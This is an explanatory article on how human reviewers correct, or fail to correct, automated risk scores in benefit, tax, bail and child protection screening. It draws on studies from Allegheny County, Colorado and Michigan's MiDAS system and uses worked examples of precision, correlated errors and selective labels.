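# How well human review corrects automated risk scores in welfare, tax and security screening

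## Risk scores, stages of review and kinds of error

Public bodies receive more benefit claims, tax returns and visa applications than their staff can examine individually, so many now use risk scores to choose which ones to check. A risk score is a number or category that ranks people or cases by the estimated likelihood of a problem, such as an undeclared partner or understated income. Some scores come from a fixed rule, such as adding ten points for a recent change of address, and others from a statistical model trained on past cases. The agency sets a threshold and sends each case above it, called a flagged case, to an official.

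Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) works this way with advances, the loans it makes to people who have just started on Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit. Since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, a model trained on past fraudulent requests has scored each new request, and staff look at those above the threshold. According to DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee then reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines the advance. In its fairness assessment of the model, DWP calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard". How much such a review corrects is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the stage at which the official reviews the case and what information the official can see.

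### One claim, from score to court

A hypothetical woman receives housing support as a single parent. Overnight, a model compares her record with past cases and gives her a risk score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the threshold of 0.75. Her score is high mainly because a credit register still lists her former partner at her address.

At the first review stage, a file checker reads the case file. A review stage is a point at which a person can drop the case, keep it or change it before the next step. The file checker sees much the same register entries that went into the score, plus the claimant's letters, and can close the case without an interview or visit. If the case stays open, an inspector interviews the claimant or visits her flat, and may learn things that aren't in any database. A decision-maker, often a third person, then rules on whether she loses the benefit or owes money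 back. If she objects, another official in the same agency reconsiders the ruling. If that fails, she can go to court.

The agency sends cases to the desk check and the visit, but an objection or lawsuit starts only when the claimant acts. Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a right to human intervention after the fact puts the work on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right. Objections and lawsuits therefore correct only the errors that claimants complain about, and nobody objects to a payment that the agency should have refused.

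The file checker decides whether a case is worth investigating, while the decision-maker settles whether the claimant broke the rules and what should happen as a result. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a survey of US federal agencies, draws the same distinction between tools that help an agency pick enforcement targets, such as the tax authority's predictive targeting, and tools that support rulings on benefits and licences, such as a Social Security system for catching errors in decisions. The two stages need different standards. Selection may still be acceptable if half of the cases that go to a home visit turn out to be in order, but the process has failed if half of the people who lose their benefit did nothing wrong.

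Real systems can combine selection and decision. The DWP employee who receives a flagged advance also approves or declines it, so one person selects and decides in a single step. Selection itself also burdens claimants. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that risk scores determine how much proof people must give their council to get benefits. People with low scores may need only copies of documents, it says, while those with high scores are asked for originals and sometimes get follow-up calls or a home visit.

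### False positives, false negatives and the pull of the score

The single parent in the example is a false positive, meaning a flagged case in which nothing is wrong. A false negative is a case with a real problem that the score does not flag or a reviewer clears, such as a claimant with undeclared earnings whose score is 0.40. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem. Precision is the share of the cases kept at a given stage that have it. If inspectors visit 50 households and find a problem in 20, precision at the visit stage is 40%.

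A low base rate lowers precision even when the score looks accurate. *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019), an article by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, gives a standard illustration. A city of one million people contains 100 terrorists, and a system errs 1% of the time in either direction. It flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The article overstates the point when it concludes that better accuracy cannot fix this. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent people, it would flag about 100 of them and 99 terrorists, so roughly half the flags would be right. For a rare problem, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the size of the base rate before most flags are correct.

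The same pattern appears in official figures for a DWP tool that has nothing to do with fraud. The tool looks for urgent messages among those that claimants send through their online accounts. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* reports that in 2024 the tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%, so about 85 in 100 flags were false positives and about one in five urgent messages were missed. The department expects low precision for such a rare outcome. That may be acceptable here, because a false positive only means that a member of staff reads a message that isn't urgent, but it would be much harder to justify if each flag stopped a claimant's rent.

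An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the score's recommendation. For example, a file checker who notices a claimant's separation letter and closes her case has overridden the flag. Review is nominal when a human step formally exists but the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. Even a conscientious official can perform only nominal review with 90 seconds per case and no access to the claimant's letters. Green and others call the outcome rubber-stamping.

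Reviewers with time and authority can still rely on the score in harmful ways. Automation bias means following automated advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. It takes two forms in the research that Green surveys. A checker who reads the separation letter but sends the inspector anyway because the score is high makes an error of commission. A checker who sees payslips that contradict a claim but does nothing because no flag came up makes an error of omission. Green reports that experts as well as novices are prone to automation bias, though its strength varies considerably between experiments.

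Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it when it does not. An official who distrusts the self-employed might accept every high score for a taxi driver but explain away the same score for an office clerk. Green reports something close to this among American judges, who have often decided more harshly on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence but does not prove it, because judges also see facts about the defendant that the score leaves out. Automation bias would make officials follow the score more often, while selective adherence need not change how often they follow it but does change who benefits from the exceptions.

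### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how errors combine across successive stages. Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong (a base rate of 2%). The score flags 60% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. Of the flagged claims, a reviewer keeps the flag on 90% of the wrong ones and removes it from 80% of the correct ones. A second reviewer then checks the claims that are still flagged.

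| Stage | Wrong claims remaining | Correct claims remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| After the score | 1,200 | 4,900 | 20% |
| After the first reviewer | 1,080 | 980 | 52% |
| After an independent second reviewer | 972 | 196 | 83% |
| After a second reviewer who repeats the first one's mistakes | 972 | 784 | 55% |

The last two rows show alternative scenarios for the second review. In the upper row, the second reviewer is as good as the first and errs on different cases, so the second also drops 80% of the remaining correct claims. In the lower row, both reviewers tend to misread the same files, and the second drops only 20% of the remaining correct claims.

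The odds make the mechanism plain. At each stage,

odds after = odds before × (share of wrong claims kept ÷ share of correct claims kept).

The odds that a claim is wrong start at 2 to 98. The score multiplies those odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. The first reviewer multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.20, or 4.5, and an independent second reviewer multiplies them by 4.5 again. The second reviewer who shares the first one's mistakes multiplies them by only 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, which barely changes them. A second reviewer who repeats the first one's judgement exactly keeps all 2,060 cases and leaves precision at 52%.

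An extra stage of review also lets some wrong claims through, 108 with either version of the second reviewer. The independent reviewer clears 784 people in exchange, about seven for each wrong claim let through, and the other clears 196, fewer than two for each.

More careful desk reviews, home visits or court hearings would not find the 800 wrong claims that the score never flagged, because those are among the 93,900 claims that no reviewer opens. An agency can find them only by another route, such as a tip-off or a check of randomly selected claims. The first reviewer dropped another 120 wrong claims and the second dropped 108, so 1,028 of the original 2,000 go undetected, even though the final precision is high.

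### When two checkers make the same mistake

Correlated errors are mistakes that two stages tend to make on the same cases, so the second stage corrects little. It is hard to say in general how common they are among officials who review risk scores, but other fields have studied the problem for decades, and their findings suggest where to expect it.

One cause is that some cases are hard. Engineers who build safety systems sometimes commission the same program from separate teams, hoping that the versions will fail at different moments. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises experiments showing that the gains from this practice can be significant but usually fall well short of what independent failures would give. Teams that never speak to each other still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. A benefit file for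 a couple who are partway through separating is difficult in the same way.

Another cause is that the later checker knows what the earlier one concluded. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose. A systematic review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cites observational data in which staff double-checked more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced what the second one looked at, and checks influenced in this way did not significantly reduce medication errors. A file checker who opens a case labelled "high risk" is in a similar position, because they see the score before they examine the file.

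Research on nuclear plants gives more reason for hope, because it identifies what can stop one error from leading to another. SPAR-H is a method for estimating the probability of human error. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence between actions to a shared mindset, in which one wrong reading of the situation persists from task to task. They write that more time or a different crew may help but does not guarantee independence, since a whole organisation can hold the same mistaken view. New information can end the dependence if it is strong enough to change that view. They also warn against assuming dependence everywhere, and between whole tasks they treat it as an exception that the analyst has to justify. In the claimant's case, dependence is easy to justify for a second desk check, where another official reads the same register entry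 in the same file, but much harder to justify for a home visit.

Errors can be close to independent. In a test described in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 169 examiners compared pairs of prints, and five of them made a total of six false matches. More than twenty other examiners judged each of those six pairs, and none made the same mistake, so a second examiner would very probably have caught every one. Six errors are few, and comparing prints is a narrower task than judging a household's circumstances, but the result shows that the 83% row of the table is plausible.

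### What the records leave out

The figures in the worked example depend on knowing the truth about each claim, which agencies rarely do. When the truth is recorded only for cases that somebody examined, the resulting gap in knowledge is called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) models child protection hotlines where the outcome is known only if a worker screens the call in. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medical research, verification bias, in which a test's measured accuracy can mislead when only selected patients go on to the definitive examination.

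The gap is one-sided because only some decisions produce an outcome that can be checked. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a small-loans company whose officers decided on each application. When an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right. When an officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. In welfare, outcomes are missing for the cases that nobody pursued. If the agency in the worked example investigates the claims its first reviewer keeps, its files will show 1,080 wrong claims and 980 correct ones. They will not include the 120 wrong claims that the reviewer dropped or the 800 that the score missed. A new model trained on those files would learn to flag the kinds of claims that officials already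 investigate.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail when officials examine only some cases, even if the data contain everything the human decision-maker saw. These corrections give extra weight to examined cases that resemble the unexamined ones. They fail if officials never investigate pensioners, for example, because there are no examined pensioners to weight.

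### Why override rates mislead

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, does not show how well they judge cases, though agencies often cite it as evidence that their reviewers think for themselves. In the worked example, the first reviewer drops 4,040 of 6,100 flagged cases, an override rate of 66%. A reviewer who dropped 66% of the cases at random would have the same override rate, but the remaining 2,060 cases would contain about 405 wrong claims instead of 1,080, and precision would stay at the score's original 20%. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it could reflect automation bias, nominal review, or a score so precise that a good reviewer seldom finds reason to disagree.

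The best evidence on this point comes from bail hearings in a large American city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), an NBER digest of the study. In the study itself, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether these overrides improved outcomes. They compared each judge's rate of misconduct among released defendants (missed hearings or new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of people. Using the same share ensured that judges did not look worse merely because they released more people.

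Angelova and colleagues estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by looking at the outcomes of similar defendants who came before more lenient judges. They could make this comparison because cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than chance.

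Override rates were almost no help in telling good judges from poor ones. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, in the same parts of the score range and for defendants who looked alike on paper. They differed in how they used facts outside the algorithm. Better judges reported giving weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while worse judges tended to detain more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The study covers one city and its figures rest on extrapolation, though several alternative methods gave similar results. Bail judges also make decisions about defendants, whereas file checkers select cases. The finding about rates still seems likely to hold in other settings. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022),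 a preliminary draft, reports that inspectors in one department overrode algorithms that predicted better than they did, with no gain on the department's other objectives either.

To judge whether overrides are correct, an agency has to investigate some of the cases its reviewers wanted to drop. Suppose it picks 500 of the 4,040 dropped cases at random and examines them as thoroughly as the kept ones. With the skilled reviewer, it should find about 15 wrong claims, or 3%, against 52% among the kept cases. With the reviewer who decides at random, it would find about 20% in both groups. The difference between the two percentages measures what the reviewer adds, and calculating it doesn't require the override rate.

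Unflagged claims also need to be checked. A random comparison sample consists of cases drawn by chance from the whole population and examined in the same way as flagged cases. It can be used to estimate the base rate, how much better the score does than random selection, and what the score misses. The sample has to be large when problems are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 claims would include about 20 wrong ones, with a margin of error of roughly nine either way.

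DWP keeps a sample of this sort for advances and reports that in 2024/25 its model was around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than the random control group. That ratio doesn't show the model's precision. If it is a ratio of hit rates, the model's hit rate would be 6% if the base rate were 2%, and 60% if the base rate were 20%. The ratio also doesn't measure how much the employees who review the flags contribute. Measuring that would require comparing the advances they declined with those they let through.

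A randomised trial can partly measure reviewers' errors without investigating any dropped case. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which chance decides whether a reviewer sees the score, so the two groups should contain about the same number of wrong claims. If the reviewers with the score pass on 40 more of these claims, they must have dropped 40 fewer. The method assumes that what an investigation would find does not depend on how the reviewer reached the decision, or on decisions in other cases. It estimates the difference that the score makes to reviewers, but gives only a range for the difference between reviewers and the score alone. With a single group of reviewers, the width of that range depends on how many cases they dropped that the score alone would have sent on, which in the worked example is all 4,040.

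## Child protection calls in Allegheny County and Colorado

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk score at its child protection hotline in August 2016. Until February 2019, a software fault gave some calls the wrong score without the staff knowing, which allowed researchers to study whether staff followed wrong scores. The evidence from two Colorado counties comes from a randomised trial and from transcripts of meetings in which caseworkers discussed a similar score.

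### From the call to the home visit

Pennsylvania sorts each report of suspected maltreatment before Allegheny County acts on it. The county must investigate allegations of abuse, so the risk score makes no difference to those calls. For the rest, mostly allegations of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the screener reviews the allegation, looks up the family's history in county records, such as earlier child protection cases and arrests, and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which produces the score.

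The tool displays a number from 1 to 20. Its first version used one statistical model to estimate each child's chance of removal from home and another to estimate the chance of a further call about the child. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children on the call. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the county labelled the call "mandatory" and investigated by default, but a supervisor could override this.

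A different caseworker then visits the home, speaks to people such as teachers and relatives, and decides with a supervisor whether to open a case. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), neither this investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The visit is therefore more independent than the nurses' double checks described earlier, in which the first nurse usually influenced the second, although the investigator still knows that someone thought the family worth a visit.

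Screeners had the same records before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and the county could not tell whether they had checked them. They also didn't learn what happened to the families they referred for investigation or screened out, so they had little chance to find out which judgements were wrong.

### When the displayed score was too low

The fault was in the tool's live queries to the county's databases, which sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher. The model could then score a parent with several earlier cases as if they had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score staff saw on each call with one the model later computed from corrected inputs. They left out calls on which staff had no choice. Most of the scores staff saw were equal or close to the recomputed ones, but some were far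 off.

Staff relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which calls to investigate. Of the calls displayed at 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recomputed score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Among calls that should have triggered the default, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

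The investigators' findings mostly supported these choices. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

This does not prove that screeners recognised a faulty score, since a screener who judged each call from the records without looking at the score would produce the same pattern. But the tool did affect decisions overall. Before it existed, staff investigated 58% of the calls that would have met the default, and afterwards they investigated 71%, while the rate for all calls stayed near 45%. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later paper also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest how both findings can be true. Most calls that wrongly lacked the default flag still had fairly high displayed scores, and the arrival of the tool may have led staff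 to pay more attention to family history generally.

The fault was also relatively easy for reviewers to correct, since staff could open the databases and see the earlier cases that the tool had missed. The file checker in the housing example cannot find the error this way, because the outdated register entry that raised the claimant's score is also in her file. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, screeners might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and not opened the records.

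The fault did not affect calls at random, which complicates the comparison. Fogliato and colleagues could predict the size of the error from other case data much better than chance, so they adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. After adjustment, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated calls as for correctly scored calls with the same recomputed score. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. The underestimated calls were apparently riskier than even the recomputed score implied, and staff treated them accordingly.

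### When the displayed score was too high

Staff corrected overestimates less than underestimates. At most displayed scores, they investigated calls with overestimated scores about as often as calls with correct scores. They investigated them less often only in the highest score group. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the default flag and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower figure as a sign that staff were correcting the error. In their later paper, they compared wrongly flagged calls with similar unflagged calls and found that staff investigated the wrongly flagged ones more often. Staff seem to have partly discounted false flags, which is consistent with both comparisons. The extra investigations also seemed less likely to end in services or a reopened case, as would be expected from automation bias. However, only 41 calls in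 the later sample had a false flag, and the result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

It is uncertain why correction was weaker in this direction. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that needing a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call may have pushed screeners into unnecessary investigations, but they can't establish this from their data. Another possible reason is that the fault replaced real entries with zeros, so staff could find the missing records when a call was underestimated but had nothing so obvious to find when one was overestimated. Screeners may also worry more about leaving a child in danger than about an unneeded visit.

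Officials do not always correct recommendations that are too low better than those that are too high. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway and others in which Maryland judges tended to follow mistaken sentencing recommendations for violent offences when they were too lenient and to discount them when they were too harsh.

Where the default did not apply, the overestimates may have caused little harm. Staff were slightly more likely to investigate calls with overestimated scores than correctly scored calls with the same recomputed score, but these investigations were no less likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

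### Whether experience helps

Many of the screeners had learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would correct errors equally well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined calls from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they handled at least 300 calls before the tool arrived and at least 300 after, and as junior if they started after it arrived.

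Less experienced screeners' decisions agreed more closely with the score. Senior screeners investigated more often than the others given the same displayed score and case details. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior screeners compensated better for the fault, so closer agreement with the score did not necessarily mean more automation bias. Years of service may not explain the difference, because staff who joined before and after 2016 probably had different training.

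### Racial gaps with and without staff discretion

More than half of the neglect calls in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the population is Black. Many people fear that a model trained on past decisions will repeat or widen such gaps. Fogliato and colleagues compared the share of calls that staff investigated before and after the tool was introduced with the share that the tool would have selected alone. The last column of the table shows a simulation in which the county investigates the calls with the highest displayed scores until it reaches the same overall investigation rate.

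| Calls involving | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| *Gap in points* | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| A child from a poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| No such child | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| *Gap in points* | 5 | 1 | 11 |

On these figures, staff discretion kept both gaps well below what the score alone would have produced. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one race than for the other, so the selective adherence that researchers suspect in some courts does not explain the result. They attribute the reduction to facts that staff considered and the score left out.

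Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss a similar simulation by another team as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is a fair objection to treating the last column as a policy option, but separating the staff's contribution from the score's still requires some comparison of this kind.

The researchers also disagree about whether the tool changed the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues used data from 2015 to 2017 and found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues used calls from 2010 to 2020 and found that the gap was 11 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. They also found that the gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. To check that other trends were not responsible, they used abuse allegations as a comparison group, because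 the county must investigate those whatever the score.

The longer period and larger sample may explain much of this disagreement. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed mostly among high-scoring calls, which are likely to fall under the default. Fogliato and colleagues also estimated a narrower gap for calls above the default threshold, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead a research programme on such models, so an independent replication would be useful.

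It is harder to tell whether the original gap was justified. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool was introduced, staff were 6 percentage points more likely to investigate calls about Black children than calls about white children with the same score. The difference was 9 to 10 points for children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. Using later data, Cheng and Chouldechova attribute the differences that remain at a given score to other details of the call and to the software fault. But they adjust for the allegations themselves, which could hide bias if callers describe Black families in more alarming terms.

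### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a trial they ran with 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly assigned families to a group whose risk scores caseworkers could see or a group whose scores were hidden. Families generally stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

In this county, a team of about five caseworkers decides on each call together. After the team had heard the allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For families in the treatment group, it showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score most prominent, and the estimated chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. That chance ranged from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. For control families, the tool showed no score. The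 team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision.

The score summarised the family's history, almost entirely from records the team could already read. It did not account for the new allegation. Unlike the Allegheny tool, it came with no default or recommendation, and teams could ignore it. Teams mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (p = 0.046). In the February 2026 version of the paper, the treatment group also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.03 fewer per child against an average of 0.17 (p = 0.068). The estimated reduction was 29% in the January 2025 version.

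These results are promising but fragile. None of the six kinds of visit fell significantly at the usual 5% level. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them. Their most striking result, 60% fewer children in the worst 1% of the index, comes from an analysis they had not planned. However, one check supports a real effect. For 11% of the children in the treatment group, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to use it, and those children did no better than the control group.

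Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or focus on families with high scores. Across the whole range of scores, teams investigated at nearly the same rate with or without the tool. An earlier draft of the paper reported that access to the tool slightly weakened the link between scores and investigations. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that didn't use the tool, and they now exclude those children.

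The score seemed to change which families the teams chose to investigate. Among children who were not investigated, those whose teams had the score later had 0.06 standard deviations less hospital-recorded harm than those whose teams did not, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the children that teams with the score chose to investigate, compared with 6% for teams without it.

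Grimon and Mills argue that the score saved caseworkers from having to piece together a long history, which left them more attention for what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that separate new events from old ones. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have prompted the same attention to history.

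This explanation holds only if investigations prevent a good deal of harm. Random assignment gave both groups the same average level of danger at the start, so if teams with the score dropped safer families, the families they investigated must have been in more danger. About 70% of the children were in the dropped group, and they did 0.06 standard deviations better than dropped children in the control group. The other 30% should therefore have started out about 0.14 standard deviations worse off than investigated children in the control group, but they ended up slightly better off. Visits and services would have had to make up the whole difference, and the trial cannot test this directly because it did not assign investigations at random.

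Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had used the score alone and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the score, caseworkers who had the score did at least about as well as this rule. The rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than caseworkers carried out without the score.

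The trial's evidence on Black children is weaker. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when they could see it. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may contain as few as 23 children. Gaps in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50 to 80%, but these changes were not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software error.

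### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, which had its own trial of a similar tool. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 calls. Only some of the teams could see the score. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each call.

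Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but found little use for those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as "useless". This was partly because the team had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them at what score they should start investigating. The screen also showed the estimated chance of removal at each score, which could have helped them set a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

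Teams accepted a score without further discussion when it agreed with their view, and usually explained it away when it didn't. In one guessing game, a caseworker predicted a score of 8, heard that it was 15, and decided to "stick with 8". Teams argued that the tool lacked context, or that it gave too much weight to history or to particular factors such as alcohol. They dropped one call with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns behind it.

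Eiermann and colleagues found only two calls on which a high score changed the decision, both times towards closer examination. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dropping an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues who already had an open case on the family.

This looks like selective adherence. The teams' objections were often reasonable, since the tool did ignore the new allegation. But it also ignored the allegation when its score agreed with the team's view, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question one of those scores.

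They also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations, found no association, and took this as confirmation that scores seldom changed decisions. That test is weaker than it seems, because Grimon and Mills found almost no association even in their control group, where nobody could see a score. The transcripts are better evidence that scores seldom changed decisions.

When teams saw the score may be one reason it could prevent injuries in Grimon and Mills's trial, while caseworkers in Douglas County mostly found reasons not to follow it. In Douglas County, teams discussed the call and reached an initial view before they opened the score, so it could only confirm or challenge that view. In the trial, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before settling on a decision, when it could still affect what they discussed. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters,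 and the counties also differed in their models and training.

The effect that Grimon and Mills describe might also not show up in the transcripts. A change of 4 points in how often teams mention custody or recent events would be very hard to detect in 207 calls, and a caseworker whose attention had shifted would not necessarily attribute the shift to the score. The true effect on injuries may also be smaller than the estimate, or zero. The separate Douglas County trial cannot settle the question because, according to Grimon and Mills, pandemic disruption and a different method of random assignment left it without the statistical power to detect effects on children.

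Scores have influenced decisions more directly elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score beside the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Together with the rise in investigations above the Allegheny default, this suggests that the weak influence of scores in the Colorado counties is not typical of child protection. A score's effect probably depends a great deal on who sees it and what they must do to depart from it.

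### Harm in families that nobody investigated

Selective labels affect most of the outcomes in these studies, meaning that whether an outcome is recorded depends on what staff decided. In Allegheny County, the records of services cover only the families that staff investigated. For calls that staff dropped, researchers can use the recomputed score to check whether the decision agreed with a working version of the model, but not whether the child was safe.

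Removals from home have a similar weakness as a measure of maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives both fell after the tool came into use, for Black and white children alike, but they define both errors by whether a child was later removed. A child who suffers harm at home without another report counts as a correctly dropped case. The model also predicts removal, so some agreement between scores and removals would be likely even if neither tracked maltreatment well.

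In Grimon and Mills's trial, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and other education staff rose by 7.6%, but either change could be due to chance.

Hospital records are the best of these sources because they also cover children whom no caseworker visited. They still miss harm that never leads to treatment, including much neglect and emotional abuse. Doctors rarely record maltreatment as a diagnosis, and the control group had only about 12 such admissions per 1,000 children. The hospital data end in June 2022, so families who entered the trial near its end had only a few months of follow-up.

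None of these studies included investigations of a random sample of the calls that screeners wanted to drop, which would have required sending investigators into homes that the screeners saw no need to visit.

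## Missing or nominal review in Michigan, Australia and Dutch childcare benefit

The caseworkers in Allegheny County and Colorado could read a family's records and depart from the score. Officials in large benefit systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands had far less room to correct a mistake, and in many cases no official reviewed the case before the agency demanded money. Michigan and Australia later reopened cases in bulk, which produced counts of the errors.

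Michigan's system applied fixed rules to mismatches between wage records and benefit claims. Australia's system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as evidence of a debt. Only the Dutch tax authority used a trained model to rank applications by risk.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. When an employer's wage report seemed to conflict with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, a claimant who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, was found by default to have committed deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice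 answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not lied on purpose. Claimants found to have committed fraud owed the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the percentages in that publication.

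| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |
| Findings upheld, approximately | 6,000 | 12,600 |

More than a third of the MiDAS findings in the final review had gone to an investigator. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) repeats a common but mistaken account, that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without any human involvement and that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The 93% comes from an earlier review, which covered 22,427 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

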